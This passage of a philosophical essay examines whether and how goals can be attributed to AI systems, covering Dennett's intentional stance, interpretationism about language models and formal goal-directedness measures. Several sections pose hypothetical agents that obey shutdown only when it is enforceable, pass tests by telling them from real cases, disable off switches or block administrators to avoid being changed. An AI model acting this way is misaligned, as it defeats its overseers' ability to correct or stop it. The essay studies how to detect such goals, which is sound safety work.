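In *True Believers*, however, Dennett calls belief "a perfectly objective phenomenon". People can choose whether to adopt the intentional stance, but its success doesn't depend on their choice. He develops an example from Robert Nozick, in which Martians can predict everything people do from physics alone. The Martians watch a stockbroker order 500 shares of General Motors and predict every movement of his fingers. But they miss that countless other movements, by him or somebody else, would have had the same effect on the market.

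Dennett then imagines a contest between one of the Martians and a human. A woman answers the telephone, and from her side of the conversation the human gathers that someone is driving home within the hour, bringing the boss to dinner and stopping for wine. The human predicts that a car will arrive with two people in it, one of them carrying a bottle. The Martian makes the same prediction, but only by calculating the whole journey, including the moment when the driver brakes and avoids a collision. To the Martian, the human's success with so little information looks like magic. Dennett concludes that the human is using a real pattern that the Martian has overlooked.

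In *Real Patterns*, Dennett proposes that a pattern in data is real if some description of the data is shorter than a bit-by-bit listing, whether or not anyone has found that description. His example is a printed grid of 900 dots in which blocks of ten black dots alternate with blocks of ten white ones. Sending the grid dot by dot takes 900 bits. If a printing fault has changed nine of the dots, the sender can instead state the rule and list the exceptions. Ten bits are enough to pick out any one of the 900 dots, so the exceptions take 90 bits, and the whole message is far shorter than 900 bits. If the fault has scrambled the grid completely, the list of exceptions is so long that the rule saves nothing.

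He applies this to the Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on and off by a single rule. A cell with exactly three neighbours on will be on at the next moment, a cell with exactly two stays as it is, and any other cell will be off. With enough cells in the right arrangement, the grid works as a general-purpose computer, so it could run a chess program. An observer who knew only the rule could predict the grid perfectly, but only by tracking a few trillion cells through a few hundred thousand moments, whereas someone who recognised the chess game could work out white's best move in their head and usually predict what happened next. The cells follow their rule as strictly as Seth's water follows the slope, but the goal of checkmate still summarises what they do.

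Dennett also argues that patterns of this kind have causal power. A sign that reads "Free Lunch" will draw a bigger crowd to a restaurant in New York than to one in Tokyo, because more passers-by in New York will believe that lunch is free. Changing what passers-by take the sign to mean affects the crowd more than changing its colour. Researchers can test such a claim by varying one thing at a time, as they would with any other cause.

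These arguments establish that the pattern is real, and the pattern is enough to predict the chess machine's next move. Someone like Searle, who would call the machine's goal mere "as-if" intentionality, can agree that the pattern is real but deny that it amounts to a desire.

### What follows for the dependence claim

Dennett reverses the order of the dependence claim, which requires a system to count as cognitive before we can attribute goals to it. The observer first tries the intentional strategy, predicting the system's behaviour by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. Success in prediction justifies the attribution. The observer looks inside the system for states that might be representations only after this. An internal state is a representation because of the part it plays in regulating the behaviour of a system for which the strategy works.

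This contradicts the evidential reading, on which one must show that a system is cognitive before attributing a goal to it. Its effect on the constitutive reading depends on what "cognitive" means. If it means having beliefs and desires in Dennett's sense, then only cognitive systems have goals, as the critics say, but any AI system whose behavior the stance predicts well enough is cognitive. If it means something more, such as being alive or conscious, the critics may be right that AI systems are not cognitive, but Dennett's account gives no reason to think that having goals requires being cognitive in that sense. So anyone who accepts the account should reject either step 2 or step 3 of the critics' argument.

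Attributing goals doesn't require accepting all of Dennett's account, which is a contested theory of what belief is. Datteri describes rational analysis, a method developed by the psychologist John Anderson. The researcher specifies a system's goal, models its environment, makes minimal assumptions about the limits of its computing power, derives the best behaviour under those limits, and compares this with what the system does. Anderson says the goal of human memory is to retrieve information when a person needs it, without suggesting that memory wants anything. Datteri says a thermostat can likewise have the goal of keeping the temperature within a range without desiring it.

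### A machine that looks up every answer

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that would pass any conversational test of up to an hour. Its programmers have written out every sensible conversation of that length. At each turn, the machine finds a stored conversation that matches everything said so far and prints the next line. An observer could predict its replies by treating it as a well-informed speaker. Block concluded that the machine would still have no more intelligence than a toaster, and therefore that intelligence can't consist in behaviour alone.

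The usual reply is that nobody could build the machine. If a conversation has 100 turns and there are only ten sensible things to say at each, there are 10<sup>100</sup> conversations to store, while the observable universe contains roughly 10<sup>80</sup> atoms. Dennett similarly argues in *True Believers* that small increases in what a system can do tend to multiply its internal complexity, so a finite brain that copes with almost unlimited new situations must use some compact and extensible method. If the stance predicts a real system's behavior over a very wide range of cases, that is good evidence that the system isn't just looking up its responses.

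Block knew that the machine was impossible in practice, but he only needed it to be conceivable, so the reply does not refute his point about the concept of intelligence. The reply also treats behaviour as evidence of a system's internal workings, which implies that those workings matter.

But Block's machine is a counterexample to a theory of mind, not a problem for prediction. Suppose an AI agent ran on a complete table of this kind, and the table listed sabotage in exactly the situations where a skilled planner would choose it. The agent would be as dangerous as the planner, and an observer could predict it correctly by attributing the planner's goals to it. Prediction fails only if the table is incomplete. The chess program's stored table may be incomplete, and any table that someone could actually build would be.

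### Lightning, clams and apple trees

DeVita, in *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?*, objects that theories of this kind attribute mental states to too many artificial systems. Dennett is open to this objection because he says that the strategy works on clams, which will not open until they are convinced that danger has passed, and on apple trees, some varieties of which are "cautious" about concluding that it is spring. He says it even works a little on lightning. An electrician who used the strategy to protect Dennett's water pump told him that lightning always wants the best way to the ground but sometimes gets tricked into taking the second-best.

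Dennett declines to sort these cases into real believers and things that people merely treat as believers. He thinks the task would either be endless or have to be ended by decree. He does exclude the lectern, because nobody learns anything new about it from the strategy. But what counts as new depends on what the observer already knows. An engineer learns nothing new about a thermostat from the intentional stance, and Nozick's Martians would learn nothing new about people. The test from *Real Patterns* avoids this problem because it compares the lengths of descriptions, regardless of who has thought of them. By that standard, attributing goals to a chess computer shortens the description enormously, while attributing them to a thermostat shortens it hardly more than describing its switch does.

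Attributing goals too freely does little harm to arguments about risk if people keep track of what each attribution predicts. Saying that lightning wants to reach the ground predicts which path it will take, but gives no reason to expect it to wait until nobody can stop it. The danger is that people will attribute a goal to a system on as little evidence as lightning requires, then draw the conclusions that would follow for something that plans.

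*Grokking the Intentional Stance*, a summary of Dennett for people who work on AI safety, similarly proposes that researchers stop debating whether future systems will "be agents" and ask how much sense it will make to treat a given system as one. It adds that there is no observer-independent fact about whether a system is an agent. This claim fits Dennett's view only loosely, because he insisted that the pattern is there regardless of who is looking.

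### The case that nobody has observed

Predictive success is measured on past cases, but people who worry about AI systems often care most about a case that has not happened yet. Carlsmith, in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, says that controlling an AI system's motivations requires its good behaviour on safe inputs to carry over to dangerous ones on the first try that matters for safety. Developers can't build up a record of dangerous cases beforehand if a single failure might be a disaster.

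Suppose an agent has obeyed an order to stop in all of 1,000 tests. One observer says its goal is to do its task and to stop when told. Another says its goal is only to do its task, and that it stops because it believes people can force it to. Both observers predicted every result. If future cases are like the tests, they can be 95% confident that the agent will disobey less than about 0.3% of the time. But this figure doesn't apply to the first order that nobody can enforce, and the observers disagree about whether the agent will obey it.

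Dennett accepts that two interpretations of a person can both predict well overall and still disagree about an important case. In *Real Patterns*, Brown and Jones interpret a woman called Ella differently, and both have good records of predicting what she does. Then Brown predicts that she will decide to kill herself, and Jones disagrees. If she does kill herself, Jones may put his mistake down to noise, as Brown did when he wrongly predicted whether she would order steak or lobster. Dennett thinks there may be no deeper fact about whose interpretation was right. That may be acceptable in a theory of belief, but anyone responsible for Ella's safety has to treat the two mistakes very differently, and a high overall success rate can conceal the more serious one.

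A defender of the stance can reply that an attribution should also predict cases unlike the ones that suggested it. In the example, testers could give the agent convincing but false evidence that nobody can enforce the order. If the agent stops anyway, the second observer was wrong, or at least has to invent a special explanation for this case. An attribution that has passed many deliberately varied tests deserves more trust than one that only fits a routine.

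This is good advice, but it doesn't fully answer the objection. To draw conclusions about the real case from the tests, the observers have to assume that the agent treats the two alike. An agent that stops only when it has to could pass every test if it can tell a test from the real case. Anyone who argues that it can't tell, or that the same process controls its behaviour in both cases, is assuming something about its internal structure.

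Dennett shows why the structure matters by comparing two ways a computer can draw a pattern of black and white blocks. It can print the pattern exactly and then add random faults, or it can start with blurred clusters of dots and sharpen them until edges appear. The results look much alike, but the first process nearly always puts an edge at the tenth dot, while the second sometimes puts it at the ninth or the eleventh. Dennett says it can be rational to ignore the difference and use the simplest description. But an observer worried about rare departures from the pattern has to account for the difference, because the two processes depart from the pattern in different places.

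Dennett distinguished two claims. The first is that people's behaviour has the pattern the stance picks out, and the second is that a similar pattern inside their brains produces it. He was certain of the first and thought some version of the second would prove true. The objection from unobserved cases shows that someone who relies on a prediction far outside the tested range often needs something like the second claim as well.

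An interpreter can examine a system's internal workings and still interpret it in terms of beliefs and desires. The Decoder recounts that the philosopher Donald Davidson imagined an interpreter who has only a stranger's behaviour and utterances, while David Lewis gave the interpreter all the physical facts. Lewis's interpreter could examine the agent's internal workings to check whether information about enforcement affects its decision to stop, without finding out whether the agent is conscious or alive.

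### What language models want

Philosophers who apply this approach to language models usually call it interpretationism or interpretivism. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, start from the idea that a language model is a cultural technology like a printing press, which passes on what people have written and creates no new content. They find this hard to reconcile with cases in which a model makes up a new name and uses it to refer to something new. One explanation would be that the model has beliefs, desires and intentions. On the interpretationist view, it has them if attributing them to it explains its behaviour well. They stress that, on this view, a model can have these attitudes without being intelligent or conscious, and without having an internal state that corresponds to each belief.

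Lederman has also worked with Simon Goldstein on an interpretationist account of what ChatGPT wants. An interpretationist compares rival attributions of goals by how well they predict behavior. If ChatGPT wanted to produce likely continuations of text, it might well respond to "What is the capital of Australia?" with more quiz questions, since lists of questions are common on the web. It answers the question instead, which better fits the goal of helping the user. But answering fits the goal of pleasing the user equally well. To tell these two goals apart, an observer needs a case in which the user is wrong and hopes for agreement.

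Asking the chatbot what it wants wouldn't settle the matter. Dennett warns that language makes people state desires more precisely than they have them. A customer who orders baked beans has no particular number in mind, but would have to make one up if the waiter asked how many. An interpretationist treats a chatbot's statement about its desires as one more piece of behaviour to predict. Some philosophers want evidence beyond behaviour. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein investigate whether language models have internal representations and whether they have dispositions to act.

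Others deny that language models could have the relevant states. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* that a language model's outputs would have literal meaning only if certain intentions lay behind them, and that language models can't plausibly have such intentions.

Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, offers a vocabulary that both sides can use. A system has a quasi-belief if its behaviour allows an interpreter to treat it as having the corresponding belief, and quasi-desires work in the same way. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, quotes Chalmers's explanation that interpretivists define belief itself in exactly this way. They offer the definition as a theory of what belief is, whereas Chalmers only stipulates what he means by a new word. He therefore takes no position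 on whether language models have real beliefs. In a 2026 lecture also titled *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, he describes them as "at least" quasi-agents, which leaves open the possibility that they are more than that.

Congdon finds the terms useful. He suggests that Anthropic's model Claude quasi-believes in the importance of animal welfare, and that it seems to have had a quasi-desire to send appreciative emails to famous computer scientists. He also considers the objection that the definition would cover ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that used simple templates to turn its users' statements into questions. This is the liberality objection again, and the thermostat example suggests how to answer it. ELIZA may have a few quasi-beliefs, but a list of its templates predicts its replies better than those quasi-beliefs do.

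Chalmers's terms considerably weaken the critics' argument. If a critic insists that Claude has only quasi-goals, someone who fears that an agent will disable its off switch can accept the correction and restate the fear in terms of quasi-goals. The important question is whether the quasi-goal predicts the agent's behaviour in the new situation, and the prefix "quasi" doesn't help answer it. The prefix may even hide a problem, since a language model's behaviour can vary between contexts in ways that a person's usually doesn't.

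Chalmers argues that a user talks to a quasi-agent narrower than the model, a virtual entity tied to the memory of a particular conversation. Two conversations with the same model could then involve two quasi-agents with different quasi-desires. A tester who has identified one quasi-agent's quasi-desires would need further evidence, from other conversations or from the shared model, before predicting what the other will do.

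## Measuring goal-directedness from behaviour

Dennett never said how well the intentional stance has to predict a system before an observer should attribute a goal to it. Computer scientists have since proposed ways to calculate an answer. They compare a record of what a system did with what it would have done if it were pursuing a certain goal, and express the result as a probability or a score. Two people who make the same assumptions will get the same number, so if they disagree about a system, they can find out which assumption they differ on.

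### Agent or device

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) compares two ways of describing a system. A device description says directly which output follows which input, such as turning whenever there is a wall ahead. An agent description names a goal and says that the system usually takes the action that best serves that goal. Both kinds can fit any system, so the observer uses Bayes' rule to find out which makes the observed behaviour more probable.

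The test world is a grid with walls and four balloons. The system is a triangle that can move up, down, left or right. In a device description, its next move depends only on its last move and on what is in the cell in front of it. There are four possible last moves and six kinds of cell, which makes 24 contexts. In an agent description, the triangle is trying to reach one of the balloons, and at each step it makes a best move with a fixed probability that the observer doesn't know.

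The calculation goes as follows:

1. For each balloon, work out which moves would have been best at every step.
2. Find the probability of the actual moves if that balloon was the goal, averaged over every degree of reliability from never making a best move to always making one.
3. Average the results for the four balloons. Call this M(agent).
4. Find the probability of the same moves averaged over all the device descriptions. Call this M(device).
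5. Combine the two:

P(agent | behaviour) = M(agent) / (M(agent) + M(device))

This formula gives the two kinds of description equal probability before the observer has seen anything.

The following example of the comparison uses the paper's formulas but does not appear in the paper. Suppose the triangle makes five moves, and each is the only best move towards the red balloon. A triangle that made the best move with probability r would do this with probability r<sup>5</sup>, and the average of r<sup>5</sup> over all values of r from 0 to 1 is 1/6. Red is one of four possible goals, so M(agent) is at least 1/4 × 1/6 = 1/24, since the other three goals can only add to it.

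M(device) depends on where the moves took place. If the triangle made the same move five times in the same context, such as an empty corridor, M(device) is 1/56. If each move took place in a different context, no move helps a device description to predict the next one, so each has a probability of 1/4 and M(device) is 1/1024. The probability that the triangle is an agent is therefore at least 0.70 in the first case and at least 0.98 in the second. It is higher in the second case because a device would need five separate rules that all happened to lead to the red balloon, whereas in the corridor a single rule of going straight on explains the moves almost as well as a goal does.

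These results also depend on the equal starting probabilities. An observer who initially thought that only one system in ten was an agent would instead reach probabilities of about 0.21 and 0.83.

Orseau and colleagues chose the triangle's moves themselves to see how the formula would classify them. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the formula classified it as a device with near certainty. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, its moves were about 940 times as probable under the agent description as under the device description. The formula still classified the triangle as an agent when it took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, though 36 would have been enough, because that balloon was so hard to reach that a device would seldom have got there. When the triangle moved at random for 100 steps, the formula classified it as a device with probability 0.92. The formula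 has only two categories and must put random movement in one of them, so this result doesn't mean that the triangle was following a rule.

Some of the results depended heavily on which descriptions were available. A triangle that turned whenever it met a wall was classified as a device. An onlooker might have said that it wanted to avoid walls, but the list of possible goals contained only balloons. Another triangle headed for one balloon and then turned back for a different one. It was classified as a device when the agent descriptions kept one goal for the whole journey. Once Orseau and colleagues allowed the goal to change occasionally, the same moves were clearly classified as those of an agent.

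An "agent" in this sense doesn't have to plan. Orseau and colleagues give the example of the part of AlphaGo that proposes moves, which plays Go at a high level purely by reacting to the position, without searching ahead. A mechanical description would be a very long list of numbers, while "it wants to win at Go" is short. Predicting that a system will plan around a safeguard therefore requires more evidence than showing that it is an agent in this sense.

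Orseau and colleagues also describe an idealised version in which the observer considers every possible computer program as a device description and gives shorter programs more weight. Some of these programs are planners with a goal written into them, so the agent description's advantage over the best device description can never exceed the length of the planner's code. Penalising programs that take a long time to run could avoid this problem, but the penalty would not apply to the planning in agent descriptions, so almost everything may then look like an agent. Orseau and colleagues suggest correcting for this with a heavier penalty on complicated goals. The reasons for these adjustments do not come from the system's behaviour.

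### The mouse and the cheese

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) treat goal-directedness as a matter of degree instead of classifying systems as either agents or devices. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), is higher the better an observer can predict a system's decisions by assuming it pursues a given utility function.

Their example is a mouse in the middle of a grid, with a piece of cheese to its left or its right. The mouse can tell which side the cheese is on, and it goes towards the cheese with probability 0.8. To calculate its MEG, an observer does the following:

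1. Choose a decision and a utility function. Here the decision is which way the mouse goes, and the utility is 1 if it gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't.
2. For each average utility that a mouse could achieve, find the most random policy that achieves it. Entropy is a measure of randomness, which explains the name. Choosing the most random policy means assuming nothing about the mouse beyond its goal and how successful it is.
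3. Out of these imagined policies, pick the one that best predicts what the real mouse does.
4. Subtract the score of someone who predicts by guessing at random.

In symbols:

MEG(π) = max<sub>π*</sub> E<sub>π</sub>[ Σ ( ln π*(D | what the system observes) − ln(1/n) ) ]

Here π is the system's actual policy, π* is one of the imagined policies, and D is a decision with n options. The sum covers all the decisions, and E<sub>π</sub> is the average over what happens when the system follows π. The logarithms are natural, so the unit is the nat.

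The imagined policy that best predicts this mouse also goes to the cheese with probability 0.8. The average log probability it gives to the mouse's choice is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50. For a random guess, the average is ln 0.5 = −0.69. The mouse's MEG is the difference, 0.19 nats. A mouse that always went to the cheese would be perfectly predictable and would score 0 − (−0.69) = 0.69 nats.

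MacDermott and colleagues prove three properties of the measure:

- Multiplying all the utilities by the same number (other than zero), or adding the same number to all of them, leaves the score unchanged. The older method from which they developed MEG doesn't have this property. By that method, a mouse that always goes to the cheese looks more goal-directed if the utilities are 2 and −2 than if they are 1 and −1, although the goal is the same.
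- The score is never below 0, which is what a completely random policy gets. It is never above the sum of ln n over all the decisions, which a policy gets if it is the only best one or the only worst one.
- The score is 0 if nothing the system decides can affect the utility.

The maximum MEG score rises with the number of decisions, so a mouse that faced ten such choices could score up to 6.9 nats. MacDermott and colleagues interpret MEG as the amount of evidence that a policy is goal-directed rather than random, and a longer task can provide more of it. An observer therefore can't rank two systems by their scores on tasks of different lengths.

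Because of the second property, a mouse that always goes away from the cheese scores 0.69, the same as one that always goes to it. MacDermott and colleagues accept this, because failing every time is no more likely to be an accident than succeeding every time. They note that anyone who prefers a negative score for avoidance can multiply the score by −1 whenever the system does worse than chance. An observer who forgot that the unadjusted score doesn't distinguish pursuit from avoidance could make a serious mistake, since an agent that always prevented its own shutdown would get the same score for shutdown as one that always caused it.

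Often the observer doesn't know which utility function to try, and MEG is then the highest score that any utility function in a chosen set achieves. MacDermott and colleagues tried both versions on a 4-by-10 grid with a cliff along the top edge, a goal in the top right corner and a wind that sometimes blew the system towards the cliff. As they made the policy more random, both scores fell towards zero. Then they made the task easier by extending the goal from one square to four, and calculated the best policy for each size. The score for the real goal fell, because more policies now did well and success was weaker evidence of trying. The score with an unknown goal stayed higher, because the best policy always went to the nearest goal squares and so looked like the policy of a system that wanted only those squares, a narrower goal than the one used to compute the policy.

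They also prove that if a system's decisions can affect a later outcome only through an earlier one, the system scores at least as high for the earlier outcome as for the later one. For example, a system that is goal-directed about next week must also be goal-directed about tomorrow. An observer can therefore put an upper limit on the later score without waiting for the later outcome. But a high score for an outcome doesn't show whether the system is pursuing it for its own sake or as a means to something else. An agent that reliably kept itself running would score highly for staying in operation either way. This hardly matters for Bostrom's argument, according to which an agent that values survival only as a means would behave the same way.

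### What the observer has to supply

Both measures need a boundary around the system, a list of possible goals, and a model of the environment. Orseau and colleagues assume that the observer has identified the system and knows its inputs and outputs. They work out the best moves from a map of the grid. MacDermott and colleagues need to run other policies in the same environment, so a record of past behaviour isn't enough. They also have to choose which outcomes to measure, and a policy that aims at something they left out may get a misleadingly low score.

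Where an observer draws the boundary of a system can change which goal they find. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) discusses a common design for learning systems with two parts, an actor and a critic. The critic tries to predict how much reward each action will bring, and the actor tries to choose actions that the critic rates highly. Neither part is maximising the reward itself, but an observer who draws the boundary around both can predict the whole system well by supposing that it is. An observer who looked only at the actor would correctly attribute a different goal to it.

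Neither measure depends on whether the system is cognitive. The mouse example uses only three variables: where the cheese is, which way the mouse goes, and whether it gets the cheese. A real mouse, a robot and a short program with the same probabilities would all score 0.19. As with the torpedo, the observer has evidence of a goal without establishing whether the system has a mind. This makes the evidential reading of the dependence claim harder to defend, but doesn't affect the constitutive reading.

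### Every policy maximises something

The oldest objection to measures of this kind is that they are too easy to satisfy, because every policy maximises some utility function. The simplest such function gives every outcome the same value, so all policies do equally well. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) add in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that one could say a rock's goal is to convince all observers that it is a rock.

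McGregor and colleagues prove a stronger version for their own framework, in which the observer attributes an imagined environment and a success event to the system as a pair. Any policy that isn't random is the only best policy for some such pair. The proof imagines an environment in which the system can no longer succeed if it ever does anything other than what it actually does. A system that repeats the same meaningless sequence forever would be perfectly rational if it believed it was in such an environment.

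MacDermott and colleagues answer the objection by excluding the system's own actions from its possible goals. They concede that, with a flexible enough set of utility functions, every non-random policy gets the maximum score for its own actions, so it wouldn't be very informative to measure how far a language model aims to produce the text it produces. If the utility can depend only on results in the world, such as where the cheese ends up, many policies score low. Jørgensen and colleagues say that the constant utility function makes no false predictions but no substantial ones either. They call an agent non-trivial only if some change in how the rest of the world works would lead to a different policy. A mouse would meet this condition if swapping the doors that lead to the cheese made it change its route.

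A third answer is to divide the starting weight among all the goals the observer allows, so that each goal gets less when there are more of them. In the example with five moves, suppose the observer drops the balloons and allows every possible sequence of five moves as a goal. There are 4<sup>5</sup> = 1024 such sequences, so whatever the triangle does, one of these goals fits it perfectly. But each goal starts with a weight of only 1/1024. When the observer adds up the contributions of all the goals, M(agent) comes to exactly 1/1024, the same as for random guessing. The probability that the triangle is an agent drops from at least 0.70 to about 0.05 if all the moves were in one context, and from at least 0.98 to 0.5 if they were in five.

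The objection is correct that some goal always fits, but a fit is evidence only if the observer could easily have failed to find one. When the observer lists four balloons beforehand as a triangle's possible goals, all four can fail to explain its moves, and in most of the trials at least three did. The objection is much stronger against someone who watches an AI agent do something strange and only afterwards thinks of a goal that would explain it.

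### Missing cheese, finer goals and a second mouse

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) use MacDermott's mouse to argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. They first take away the cheese. A mouse looking for it then does no better than one wandering about, so the measure can't tell them apart. They next replace the cheese with a black hole that swallows the mouse whichever way it goes, so again no policy is better than any other.

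MEG is 0 for every policy in both cases. Without cheese, the third of the proven properties applies. With the black hole, every policy has the same result, so the most random policy with that result chooses by coin toss, and comparing it with random guessing gives 0. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that 0 is then also the highest score any mouse could get, so it doesn't show that the mouse lacks the goal. They are right, but MacDermott and colleagues don't claim otherwise. They interpret a score of 0 as no evidence of goal-directedness, which they say doesn't necessarily mean a lack of it. MEG can provide evidence about whether a mouse likes cheese only if the grid contains some.

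The example does reveal a real difficulty, since a system may have a goal and be unable to reach it. A mouse with no sense of smell might want cheese badly and still score 0. In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, Everitt, Garbacea and colleagues (2025) deal with this by first testing a system's abilities and then comparing its performance on a task with the best it could have managed with those abilities. A system that makes full use of them scores 1, and one that performs no better than chance scores 0. By this standard, a system that is bad at measuring can be fully goal-directed about building a tall tower even if its tower isn't the tallest possible. Rajcic and Søgaard think this method could in principle deal with the stone and the black hole as well. It only works, however, for tasks where researchers can list the relevant abilities.

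Rajcic and Søgaard's second objection is about how finely an observer should describe a goal. A mouse that keeps going to the cheese may want that particular piece or any cheese, perhaps even cream cheese, and it may want to eat the cheese now or only to have it for later. They ask whether the mouse would have achieved its goal if somebody gave it the legal rights to the cheese. An observer can always add a condition to a goal and get a narrower one that fits the same behaviour, and they see no general way to decide between the two. MacDermott's cliff experiment accidentally produced a case of this when the measure favoured the nearest squares over the whole goal region.

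An observer doesn't always have to decide between a narrower and a broader goal. Somebody who wants to keep mice out of a kitchen that contains only cheddar doesn't need to know whether they also seek cream cheese. The distinction matters when the two goals lead to different behaviour in a case the observer cares about. Rajcic and Søgaard give the example of a language model on a server that tries to stop people from getting administrator access. Its goal might be to keep everyone out, or only to keep out people who would change the model. With the first goal, it would try to block an administrator who only wanted to install a printer; with the second, it would not. But if everyone who has tried to get access so far wanted to change the model, its past behaviour fits both goals.

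Rajcic and Søgaard then put a second mouse in the grid. Each mouse can smell the cheese and takes account of what the other does, so their decisions depend on each other and the causal diagram contains a cycle. The usual method of calculating probabilities one variable at a time no longer works. If the mice are competing and one walks away from the cheese, the other has to judge whether the first is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell, and the answer depends on what the first mouse expects the second to think. Game theorists have methods for such cases, but Rajcic and Søgaard point out that the amount of computation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

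This limit is practical rather than one of principle, but it is serious because AI agents increasingly deal with people and with one another. Jørgensen and colleagues use a type of causal model designed for several agents to ask when an observer may treat a group as a single agent. Their answer is again that the group counts as one if treating its joint actions as rational and goal-directed predicts what it does. They apply this to voting systems, and calculate how far different rules for counting votes make a set of voters behave like one agent. They study this because they worry that several simple AI systems might together pursue a goal that none of them has individually. But small examples and voting rules are much easier to model than a large group of language-model agents, so the practical limit remains.

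Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a score for goal-directedness describes the relation between a system and the model used to study it, rather than an underlying property of the system. They would prefer researchers to run realistic simulations with many agents and see what kinds of behaviour develop, though they admit that such simulations may go out of date as people find new uses for AI agents. They are also open to the view that the measures are useful tools, provided that researchers state their assumptions and apply the measures only where those assumptions hold. This concession brings their practical advice fairly close to what MacDermott and colleagues say about the limits of MEG.

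### Whether agents differ in principle from everything else

McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) go further in *Formalising the intentional stance 2*, the companion to McGregor's first article. They say that their results call into question whether behaviour can distinguish agents from non-agents even in principle, and they name the method of Orseau and colleagues as one that assumes it can. According to their theorem, the policies for which some combination of goal and belief specifies exactly what to do are exactly those that aren't random, which include a clockwork toy's as well as a chess program's.

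The theorem depends on complete freedom to attribute strange beliefs. Orseau and colleagues don't allow this freedom, since their agent descriptions use the real map of the grid and four balloons. So the two results are compatible. Behaviour can't show by itself that a system is an agent, but it can make this probable when combined with a view about which goals and beliefs are plausible. McGregor and colleagues accept that some attributions must be better than others, and call it a crucial limitation that their framework can't yet rank them. They doubt it would ever be useful to explain a real system by attributing to it the belief that it must do exactly what it does.

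Their framework also shows how closely beliefs and goals depend on each other. Suppose a system needs to succeed at least once. On the first step it succeeds with probability 0.9 and moves into room X. Otherwise it moves into room Y. It can't tell the rooms apart, and it never learns whether it has succeeded. In room X, action A would bring a second success, and in room Y, action B would bring the first. The best choice is B, which guarantees at least one success because the system has already succeeded if it is in room X. With A, the probability is only 0.9. An observer who saw it choose B might conclude that it believed it was in room Y. Another might conclude that it knew it was probably in room X and didn't care about a second success. The behaviour fits both interpretations, and would still fit both if the observers correctly updated the attributed beliefs as new information came in.

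Randomness causes a different problem. McGregor and colleagues discuss the absent-minded driver, a puzzle from decision theory. In a simplified version, the driver has to take the second motorway exit to get home, but the exits look the same and he can't remember whether he has already passed one. If he always turns off, he leaves at the first exit, and if he never does, he misses both. His best policy is to toss a coin at each exit, which gives him a 25% chance of getting home. Nobody with his memory could do better, but his MEG is 0, because the measure gives 0 to every completely random policy. A measure that takes account of a system's abilities, as Everitt and colleagues propose, could give him the highest score if memory was one of the abilities it considered.

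Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, propose a test that uses a system's internal states instead of comparing predictions. (A POMDP is a decision problem in which the system sees only part of its situation.) They assume the observer knows these states and how they change. The observer tries to match each state to a set of beliefs. The match is acceptable if the beliefs change according to Bayes' rule as new information arrives, and if the system always takes the best action given its beliefs and some goal. The beliefs must be consistent, but they may be wrong about the world. The test rules out some interpretations that fit the system's behaviour but have nothing to do with what happens inside it. However, it requires exact updating, which they admit excludes systems that only approximate it.

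### Predicting with a model that somebody chose

Abel and colleagues argue that an observer can't decide whether a system is an agent without first settling where its boundary is, which variables to consider as causes of its actions, which goals count as meaningful, and which changes in its behaviour count as adapting. They call these choices a reference frame and describe them as arbitrary. Their argument is philosophical, and they leave the mathematical definition of a frame to future work. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, a 2026 paper, objects that agency would then be a property of perspective rather than an objective feature of a system.

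This dependence on a frame matters less than it seems to for someone who wants to predict a system. A car's speed also depends on a frame of reference, but someone at the roadside and someone in another car can both work out correctly whether the two cars will collide, even though they measure different speeds. The comparison is imperfect because physicists have exact rules for converting a speed from one frame to another, and nobody has such rules for goals. But in both cases, a choice of frame leads to predictions that can be wrong. Abel and colleagues suggest that observers might choose between frames by how accurate the resulting predictions are.

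The triangle provides a simple test. After it has made five best moves towards the red balloon, the observer arranges the grid so that the next best move falls in a context the triangle hasn't met before. That move has a probability of about 0.86 under the agent description and 0.25 under the device description, which contains no information about the new context. The observer chose to consider balloons, but that choice doesn't affect the triangle's next move. A few more tests of this kind would settle, for practical purposes, which description fits better, even between observers who started with very different opinions.

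A more serious problem arises when the frame omits a goal that matters or when the tests never distinguish between two goals that it includes. MacDermott and colleagues warn that MEG applies only to the situations in which the observer measured it, and that a goal may predict behaviour well there only because it correlates with the real one. They add that two almost identical policies can get very different scores if their first moves lead them to different parts of the environment. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) makes the related point that capable systems may behave well because it is useful to them, so good behaviour is increasingly weak evidence of good goals.

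The agent that obeyed an order to stop in 1,000 tests did so either because stopping was part of its goal or because people could force it to. Each test result is equally likely under both explanations, so by Bayes' rule the ratio between the explanations' probabilities never changes. An observer who thought them equally likely before the tests should still think so after the thousandth.

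## Telling apart goals that fit the same behaviour

To find out why the obedient agent stops, observers need a case where the two explanations predict different behaviour, such as an order to stop that the agent believes nobody can enforce. Suppose the agent would stop with probability 0.95 if stopping is part of its goal, but only 0.10 if it stops only because people can force it to. An observer who thought the two explanations equally likely and then saw the agent stop should raise the probability that stopping is part of its goal to 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.10), or about 0.90.

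### Changing what an outcome is worth

Psychologists who study animals have long faced the same problem. A rat that presses a lever and receives food may be pressing to get the food, or it may have a habit of pressing whenever it sees the lever. Both explanations predict that it will press again tomorrow.

The standard way to separate them is outcome devaluation. Experimenters first train the rat to press a lever for food. Then, away from the lever, they make the food unattractive, for example by making the rat ill after it eats some. Finally, they put the rat back with the lever and count how often it presses, without giving it any food. If the rat was pressing to get the food, it should now press less, whereas a rat pressing out of habit should press about as often as before. The experimenters withhold the food because even a rat pressing out of habit could learn by trial and error to stop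 if each press delivered food it now disliked.

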